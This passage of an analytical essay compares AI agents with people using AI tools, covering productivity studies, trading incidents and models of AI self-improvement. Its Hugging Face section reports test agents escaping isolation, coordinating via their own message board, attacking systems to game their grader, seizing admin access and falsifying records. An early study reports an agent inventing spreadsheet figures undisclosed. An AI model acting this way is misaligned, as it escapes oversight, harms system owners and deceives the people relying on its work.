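The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's, but on tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, and the two systems with cost estimates were over 90% cheaper. Some failures were worrying. For example, one agent couldn't read the figures on scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the difference in quality is probably out of date, but the study is still useful for showing how people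 and agents divided the work.

In this study, the researchers took data-analysis work that an agent called Manus had failed because it couldn't find the right files. A person found the files, and Manus then did the analysis correctly in 68.7% less time than a person working alone, or about three times as fast. Secondary accounts report the 68.7% as the advantage of human-agent teams in this study, but it measures only the agent's speed on this work once it had the files.

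The 68.7% is time saved compared with a person, not an improvement in quality or a lead over the agent alone, which had failed. The researchers chose the work because the agent had failed at it, so the result doesn't show how often a person's help would make such a difference. It is a good demonstration that a small contribution from a person can rescue a whole job, though that particular contribution won't be needed once agents can find the files themselves.

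In the same study, people who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those without it, while people who had it do the entire task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct the results. This seems to favour tools over directed agents, but only about 12 of the 48 human workflows involved AI, and only about three of those handed over the entire task. The people who did so may also have been less skilled.

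### Checking, length and unwritten knowledge

Results differ a lot between fields. The table compares fields by how easily someone can check the result, how long the task takes, and how much the task depends on unwritten knowledge. The entries for unwritten knowledge are rough judgements.

| Field | Checking the result | Length | Unwritten knowledge | Result for AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard tasks | Automatic | Up to about 16 hours for an expert | Little | About half of 12-hour tasks |
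| Persuasion | A survey straight afterwards | About 14 minutes | Little between strangers | Ahead of every human group |
| Erdős problems | Automatic | Up to 72 hours for the agent | Some | Two of 68 within the budget |
| Correcting known faults in models | Benchmarks | Up to 8 hours for the human researchers | Some | Best methods ahead of the researchers' |
| Open-ended research | Expert judgement | Six days for the agents | A lot | Engineering done, both results rejected |
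| Forecasting | Certain, but after weeks or months | Minutes for a bot | Some | About level with professionals |
| Office work in 2025 | Partly automatic | One task | Some | Much faster, but less often right |

How easily results can be checked seems to matter most to how well agents perform. An agent that can score its own attempts can discard the bad ones, and developers can use the same scores to train it. The two research studies fit this pattern well. But a reliable check doesn't make a task easy. The agents failed to solve most of the Erdős problems, even though a computer could have confirmed a proof immediately.

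Forecasting is a partial exception, since the answer may not arrive for months. Developers can avoid the delay by testing a bot on past questions, using only information from before the event. People can't practise this way because they can't forget what happened. The method doesn't work for an entirely new kind of event, such as a struggle with advanced AI, because there are no past cases.

A project's length alone explains less about why agents fail than one might expect. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues worked for six days and completed the engineering, but failed at deciding what the work should establish. Longer projects involve more such decisions, and mistakes in them take longer to discover.

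Unwritten knowledge should help people most when they have worked in one place for years. The experts in METR's tests don't have this advantage, because the tasks are designed for newcomers. Unwritten knowledge has turned out to matter less in forecasting than some expected. *Telling the Future* suggests that human forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI can do the analysis.

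People with tools seem to have the most to add on tasks where results are hard to check, but they are also most likely to miss an AI's mistakes on those tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many such tasks, and that people and agents could both overlook the same errors and become confident in a wrong answer. A person who chose every step would have more chances to notice a problem than one who only read the final report, but would still need a way to tell good work from work that only looks good.

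## Observations of agents in use

Companies that use agents every day have to decide how much of the agents' work people will still read. Tests rarely show the consequences of that decision, because nobody in a test has to sell the result, repair it or defend themselves against it.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. A colleague normally reviews each one before the developer merges it.

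| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month, with 2.09 times as many pull requests per developer. Some of the increase may have had other causes, so He and colleagues also compared developers with coworkers in the same months whose use of AI hadn't changed. This more cautious method gave a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when to start using AI, so even that figure is uncertain. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, and most companies would probably gain less.

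By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Output could have risen much more than twofold if the job had consisted only of writing code, but people still had to decide what to build and review at least some of the results. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

The company handled the extra pull requests partly with more human review, but mostly by moving review to AI. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 by April 2026. The number reviewed by people rose from about 89 to about 211, while the number without human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers also approved more changes without comment. The developers who submitted the changes may have read them carefully, but many of their colleagues accepted them without looking.

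This did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results somewhat support Gwern's view that human review is often not worth the delay. But these measures would miss a security hole that nobody had found yet, or code that will be hard to change in three years.

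*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but smaller difference in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very prolific people probably account for most of it.

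### From code to products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. These figures count commits, and the extra code is useful only if it ends up in something people use.

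The increase was much smaller at later stages of development. MIT Sloan reports that developers using AI started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks in the human part of the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a standard model with an elasticity of 0.25, and with equal weights chosen here for illustration,

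output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3),

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises it by 26%, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by hardly any more than that. Doubling both A and H doubles output.

The estimate is good evidence that agents add much less to an existing organisation than their speed at one task would suggest. It is weaker evidence that agents have little advantage over people, because a shortage of human effort limits output in this model. A company that could do without the human part of the work would escape the limit, as in Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law, so the finding supports him as much as it supports Grace.

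People have only so many hours a day for apps, which may be why total usage didn't rise. Agents that wrote and released software entirely by themselves would still have to find users and compete for the same hours.

### One engineer and a million lines of code

Jarred Sumner's 2026 rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, is an extreme case of a person directing AI agents. Sumner had written Bun in the programming language Zig. He directed about 50 agent workflows over 11 days to rewrite it in another language, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic had bought Bun and that he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

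According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of Claude working at once translated 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in about two days. Two AI reviewers, instructed to look for faults, checked each change. At first the result wouldn't compile into a working program, and the agents spent about 12 hours correcting some 1,600 errors.

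The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output, looking for problems and having Claude change the workflow to fix them. When the agents were too slow, he banned slow commands and divided the work differently. But he couldn't have read everything. The new version added more than a million lines, and at one line per second for eight hours a day, reading them would have taken 35 days.

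A person who used Claude only as a tool, and chose every step, could not have finished the port in close to 11 days. That is a large gap between a person with tools and a person directing agents. Nobody knows how Claude would have done alone, because nobody ran the port without Sumner. He might have saved it from failure several times, or only made it a few days faster.

The job also suited agents unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and Bun already had a test suite that made a million checks. An engineer building a new product, with no old version to copy, would have had no such tests. The Rust version seems to work. By 19 July, Willison had found it inside Claude Code, which runs on millions of devices.

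### Which cases get counted

Sumner said that at first he didn't expect the port to work. Other engineers have presumably tried something as ambitious and failed, and few of them will have written a long article about it, so we can't infer from the Bun port how often such projects succeed.

Selection also affects the larger studies. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, but suggests that the agents may have had narrower tasks. The faster merging therefore may not mean that agents' work is easier to review. When the company that doubled its output compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change, AI-authored ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

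These cases compare people who use agents with people who use older tools or none. None includes a group that had the same models but used them only to answer questions. The comparison for Clark's search system had the same problem, and including a hundred thousand developers doesn't fix it.

### Trading without people

Stock exchanges have had longer to adapt to machines that act faster than people. In high-frequency trading, programs decide what to buy and sell, and send the orders themselves. Their owners set the strategies and limits but take no part in individual trades.

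*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measures the speed of competition between high-frequency traders. It uses messages from the London Stock Exchange to find races, in which several firms try to exploit the same price difference. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person can win such a race only by letting a tool act without them.

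Yet the races cost other investors only about 0.5 basis points, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. A pension fund that takes a week to choose its shares loses that £5 and can still do very well. The machines are overwhelmingly superior at these races, but winning them makes little difference to who ends up owning most of the shares. The machines also make their money largely from other fast traders' orders, and rivals soon match the speed of a faster machine.

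Automated traders can do more damage when something goes wrong. On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. According to the regulators' joint report, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, mostly to one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

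US exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. These circuit breakers give people time to think without requiring them to notice the problem first. People made the decision years earlier and a machine carries it out, as in Drexler's nuclear strategy but on a smaller scale.

Limits don't help if a firm doesn't set them or ignores warnings. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

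Exchanges can enforce their limits because every trade has to go through them. Trading programs also don't look for ways around the rules unless somebody designs them to. A more general agent might look for them on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

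The two main accounts are a technical report from OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on which two METR staff members worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. The table combines both accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Left each other messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
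| 27 June | Did the same during a security test | Staff investigated an alert and decided the test could go on |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared system until it failed | OpenAI replaced the system and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Started a new message board | Nobody stopped it |
| 11–12 July | Went from one Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours | |
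| 12 July | A large fraction stopped at the same moment | Investigators don't know why |
| 13 July | The rest lost access | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, connected its agents to the break-in and stopped the tests |

#### How the agents worked together

Many of the tests were unintentionally impossible. An agent stuck on one left a message asking for help, and within six hours 76 agents were posting. About 1,200 eventually took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate.

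The agents organised themselves without human help. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and others specialised in parts of the attack. They agreed on words for claiming a job or telling others to stop, but still sometimes conflicted. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the group. When one agent found a way forward, hundreds could switch to it within hours.

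The agents coordinated much better than one would expect from the benchmarks in which adding copies made results worse. Once one agent made a discovery, all of them could use it, an advantage that those benchmarks often lack. METR thinks the group did things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have done, but says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

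The group's judgement was poor. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored their tests, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Within hours of starting the message board, they had found answers the program would have accepted. But they wrongly believed it would also check how they had got the answers, so they spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI wasn't running. By 13 July they still hadn't found a general way to do it.

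#### How the defenders responded

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the break-in. Staff then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The staff first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records of the attack looked like requests for help carrying out an attack. The staff then used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. They closed the openings, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They found no sign that the attackers had altered the models or data that the public uses.

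OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked for them to be cancelled. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, except for one little-used version that it found on 29 July.

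### Agents against institutions with tools

The agents got past the defences of two technology companies, and for a weekend they moved through one company's systems faster than its staff responded. This makes it less likely that organisations with AI tools can easily keep current agents out. But human criminals also break into large companies, often with tools of their own, and nobody knows how long a skilled human team using the same model as a tool would have taken.

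The two sides didn't have equal tools either. Only OpenAI had the main attacking model, and Hugging Face couldn't use the best commercial models for part of its defence. Unequal access of this kind is a problem for Grace's argument. With equal tools, Hugging Face might have done better, or it might still have lost time over the weekend because too few people were at work. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

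OpenAI had the model and owned the computers. Its failure was mostly one of attention. On 27 June, staff saw agents using a message board and moving through the network, and let the test continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see how significant the messages were. Better tools would have helped only if someone had used them to ask the right question. Knight Capital's 97 emails are a simpler example of this failure of attention.

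Both companies recovered once they understood what was happening. This is some evidence against radical superiority, but the agents weren't trying to survive or to defeat anyone. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents that wanted lasting control might have done less on the first day and hidden better. The defenders were also lucky, because all eleven main coordinators that investigators identified had already stopped running by the time Hugging Face locked the agents out.

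The recovery isn't strong evidence in favour of people with non-agentic machines, because Hugging Face relied on agents to analyse the attack. Three investigators, who had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, also gave most of the reading to agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 worth of computing. They missed data, invented differences and often adopted the point of view of whichever attacker they were reading about.

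GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the attackers. The investigators found no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They still say they couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without it. People who want to know what a thousand agents did may have to rely on another agent's account for much of it.

#### Who wrote the accounts

Nearly everything known about the incident comes from companies with a stake in it. OpenAI chose the dates the outside investigators could examine, could remove confidential information from their report, and gave them free computing. The investigators couldn't query the main model or assess OpenAI's safeguards. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but also that some of its decisions about the report were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Hugging Face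 also has an interest in describing its own response as fast.

The agents produced some of the evidence themselves, and at least 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful falsification would be harder to find.

#### Computers that people own

All the software agents described here ran on computers that belonged to somebody else. Sumner could stop his workflows, and an exchange can refuse a firm's orders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left files and programs on other companies' machines, but the models ran at OpenAI. Karnofsky expects that AI systems that want to take over will look for somewhere safe from shutdown. None of these cases tests how hard finding such a place would be.

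Owning the computers helps only if the owner realises there is a reason to turn something off. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to part of the system they were running on. OpenAI could have stopped them at any point in the nearly eight weeks since one of its teams first saw the messages.

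## Whether an advantage in capability grows or levels off

A company that takes eight weeks to notice a problem can recover if the agents have not become more capable in that time. If AI systems became twice as capable every month, the company would face agents nearly four times as capable after the same delay. Grace's comparison therefore depends on both the current gap between agents and people with tools and how that gap changes.

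### Faster progress and a wider gap

Whether agents pull further ahead of people with tools depends on both how fast AI improves and whether developers sell their best models. If developers sell every new model as soon as it's ready, AI can improve faster each year while people with tools stay as close to agents as before. The gap can widen even while progress slows if developers stop selling their best models.

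Suppose AI's efficiency, the amount of useful work it does per unit of computing power, doubles every d months. If people get each model L months after agents start running on it, the agents' advantage is a factor of 2^(L/d). With a two-month delay, the agents are 12% ahead if efficiency doubles once a year, 41% ahead if it doubles every four months, and four times as efficient if it doubles every month. So the same delay can give agents a much larger advantage when progress is faster.

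The gap can also widen without any delay in access, because as the machine gets faster, waiting for a person to approve every step takes up a larger share of the total time.

Grace gives an economic reason to expect people to keep their access to technology. She argues that a moderately superhuman AI system has no more reason than a household to build a private stock of technology. A household does better by selling its labour and buying what others make. If AI systems' work is sold in the same way, it adds to the technology that everyone shares.

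This argument is weaker for AI research, because a developer can use its product to make the next version of the product. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI sells this kind of labour but also keeps a growing amount for itself. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, and Sumner also used an unreleased model to rewrite Bun.

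### A model of AI improving AI

Grace argues that a feedback loop isn't enough to predict an intelligence explosion, because technology already helps people improve technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the tools that engineers use to design better chips. Whether progress speeds up depends on how strong the loop is.

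The standard model describes this with a number, r. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, software efficiency goes through r doublings. If I is the total research so far, S is software efficiency, and both start at 1, then

S = I^r.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. When efficiency doubles, the same computers do twice as much research per month. But ideas may also get harder to find. To double efficiency again, the AI has to multiply the total research by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. With twice the research capacity, it takes

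2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 2 years | 25 years |
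| 0.5 | 2 | 16 years | 1,023 years |

If r is above 1, progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down, although the AI never stops improving itself. With r at 2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within 3.4 years. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so improvement would have to stop at some point, but the model doesn't predict where. Small differences near 1 also matter, since ten doublings take four times as long with r at 0.8 as with r at 1.2.

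### Estimates of r

If research input and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if efficiency doubles once while research input doubles twice, r is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which both triple every year, so r is 1, which is the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

But the estimates they review vary widely. The table shows four of them, converted into values of r. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

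| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if research input triples each year | r if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold | All of a model's training | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | All of a model's training | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Research input is hard to measure because it combines people, experiments and AI labour. Staff numbers at leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, but outsiders don't know how developers divide their spending. Now that OpenAI's internal use of AI has grown 100-fold, research input may be growing much faster than the table assumes. If so, r would be lower, unless efficiency is also growing faster.

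The estimates of efficiency have a different problem. Researchers usually work out how much a model should have improved because its developer used more computing power, and credit any remaining improvement to better software. But some software improvements help only when there is more computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

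where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, but then doubling T to 20 raises capability to 400. A developer in this position could measure rapid progress in software for years and find that it stopped as soon as the supply of new chips did. The model of AI improving AI assumes a fixed supply of chips, whereas the data come from years of rapid growth in computing power.

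The ratio is also a good estimate of r only when efficiency grows steadily. It would be less reliable during an acceleration, when people would most want to know r.

### Experiments and human steps

Researchers also have to test their ideas. Suppose doubling the amount of thinking, without running more experiments, multiplies the research done by 2^a, where a is between 0 and 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before. If a is 0.5 and r is 2, every doubling takes equally long, so the acceleration disappears. In general, progress speeds up only if r is greater than 1/a.

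Experiments use a lot of computing power. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of its products used only 10%. More efficient software reduces the computing power that many experiments need, so researchers could run more of them on the same computers. This helps less if researchers can only learn what they need from experiments on models as large as the newest ones.

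*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well thinking can replace computing power, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In the paper's main model, the two substitute well for each other. In a version that accounts for the growing size of experiments, the elasticity of substitution falls to about 0, so more thinking would achieve almost nothing without more computing power. The same data therefore support opposite predictions depending on the model, and no one has run the experiments within AI companies that might show which is right.

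Some research steps may also be beyond the AI's ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. The usual model doesn't make this distinction, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. The paper rejects this as implausible. If a developer's AI is like a first-year student, making it more efficient is mostly like adding more first-year students.

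People still have to do the steps that AI can't, and by Amdahl's law those steps limit how fast the research can go. The limit rises only when AI learns to do more of them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic reports that human review has become the slow step there as Claude writes more of the code. This limit may not last, since the company that doubled its output with AI handled much of its own review problem by having AI do reviews.

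A reader of Grace's essay predicted that people would be a "third wheel" in a cycle of AI self-improvement, and people probably would slow it down. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended research questions, the agents did the engineering and failed at deciding what to investigate. As long as this remains true, removing people would also make the research worse.

Progress can also speed up for a while and then stop. If training has two stages that each take an hour and AI can improve only one of them, it may improve that stage very quickly, but the total can never fall below an hour. Similarly, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Someone who measured r during the spurt could easily overestimate how long the acceleration would last.

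### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI progress is accelerating in a self-sustaining way, meaning that it would speed up even if developers added no staff or chips. Because AI doesn't yet do all AI research, r alone can't determine this, so they also estimate how much research output rises as AI improves.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points, and assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. If r is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration when each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

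They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold increase is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold increase.

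Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's first trial with programmers gives good reason to agree, because participants thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The survey also concerned another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the calculation is rough even if the staff were right. But 9% is an average for the whole period, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did.

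A loop too weak to sustain an acceleration can still add a lot to progress. If 15% per point corresponds to a loop strength of 1, then 9% corresponds to 0.6. Suppose better chips improve AI by 1 unit. The improved AI then contributes another 0.6 units through its research, which leads to another 0.36, and so on. The total improvement would be 2.5 times what the chips alone would have produced, but progress would still slow down if the supply of chips stopped growing.

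*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a number like the reproduction number of a disease. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because investment is growing, and it can still look ordinary just after the number passes 1. So we can't tell from the speed of progress alone which side of the threshold AI research is on.

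In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and a collaborator call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Measurements of progress

Most figures on how much AI speeds up AI research come from the companies that sell AI. The table includes figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected and an OpenAI chart that Willison describes.

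| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About 8 times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions where Claude did better than human researchers | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity of Anthropic's staff with Claude | About 4 times as high | The staff themselves |
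| Productivity of technical workers with AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | The workers, in a METR survey |
| Median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents | Near $0 in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |

Several of these figures measure the inputs to research rather than its results. Merging eight times as many lines of code doesn't make a model eight times as good, and Demirer and colleagues found that large increases in code led to much smaller increases in released software. Spending $600 a day would cost $150,000 over 250 working days, so OpenAI presumably thinks the agents are useful, but the chart doesn't show how much sooner OpenAI's next model will be ready. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra before its release to customers.

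The figure for research decisions is more relevant here, because it concerns judgement. Claude scored 64%, so it did no better than the human researcher in about a third of cases. A person who could recognise those cases might add a lot, but the medical experiments suggest that recognising them is hard.

Independent measurements also show rapid progress, though the exact rate is uncertain. METR's 50% time horizon doubled roughly every four months between o3, in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, ten months later. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 imply a doubling every two months, but the margin of error for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the latest doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to about two and a half years.

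Scores on Epoch's index rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 in at most 19 months, a rate of at least 10 points a year. Because each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of points, a steady rise represents exponential growth in computing power or software efficiency. The line would have to get steeper to show an acceleration.

Scores can also level off while AI keeps improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives an AI system the code and data from a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later, so scores now have almost no room to rise. The company adds that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. That is a fair point, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the companies' own figures.

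Earlier progress was sometimes much slower. Grace notes that chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but world champion level only in 1997. She uses this to question the idea that systems must pass quickly from ordinary human ability to far beyond it. Agents have improved much faster at programming, but programming may suit them unusually well because software can score every attempt.

In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and a group of especially successful forecasters 8%, that the rate of growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible because full automation wouldn't necessarily make progress faster. If r were 0.5, each doubling would take longer than the last even if AI did all the research.

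The Decoder summarises three futures that Anthropic considers possible. In the first, AI progress stalls, perhaps for lack of energy or chips, which Anthropic thinks unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. In the second, people keep choosing the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. In the third, AI reaches full self-improvement. Anthropic places itself in the second future, which relies on directed agents, since a company of 100 people who chose every step themselves could hardly do the work of 100,000.

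### How long leads last

If one agent became hostile, people might have to rely on tools from a rival developer, as in Understanding AI's question about humans advised by the second-best AI. The gap between the agent and people with tools would then include the lead of the agent's developer over that rival.

Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), uses ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, to compare AI developers. Arena calculates the ratings from these votes in much the same way as chess ratings. These were the top ratings in March 2026.

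| Developer | Rating | Expected share of votes for the leader against this developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 53% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 61% |

By this measure, the leading models were almost equal. The best closed model, available only through its developer, was 3.3% ahead of the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, up from 0.5% in August 2024. This lead can matter in practice. For example, Hugging Face's staff needed an open model to analyse the attack on their company.

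The ratings probably understate some differences. Voters often can't tell which of two good answers is better, and a vote on one answer can't measure whether an agent would complete a week of work. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models. It is good evidence that several companies could supply people with tools of similar quality, but weak evidence about any company's best internal system.

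The feedback model gives one condition for a lead to grow. Suppose two developers follow the same path, the follower is two months behind the leader, and the leader's first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The table shows the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's.

| r | At the start | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
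| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

The follower is always two months behind, but the gap in capability grows if progress is speeding up and shrinks if it is slowing down. Grace questions the assumption that whoever has more control now will have an even larger share of it later. In this model, that assumption holds for software efficiency only if r is above 1.

Real developers aren't isolated from each other. A follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, use its models for research and buy more chips. The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, and a follower whose computing power grew at that rate could make up a 12% disadvantage in efficiency in about five weeks. But the leader may be growing too, and investors may prefer to fund whoever is ahead.

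Sharing can also speed up the whole industry without letting any company pull away. Suppose each improvement at one of three companies leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.3 at each of the other two. Each improvement then leads to 1.2 more in total, so the companies together could sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. People with tools would see AI improve faster and faster while the gap between the best model and the others stayed small.

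A developer that wanted to keep its lead would therefore have reason to keep its best models and methods to itself. If r is low, the lost sales would be a serious drawback, because the company needs the money for chips and staff. If r is well above 1, using the model for its own research may be worth more than selling it. Developers would then have the strongest reason to withhold models when a short delay in access would put everyone else furthest behind.

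Outsiders might not find out quickly whether an advantage is growing or leveling off, because benchmarks mainly cover the models that developers let others test. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* makes visibility into the automation of AI research its first priority.

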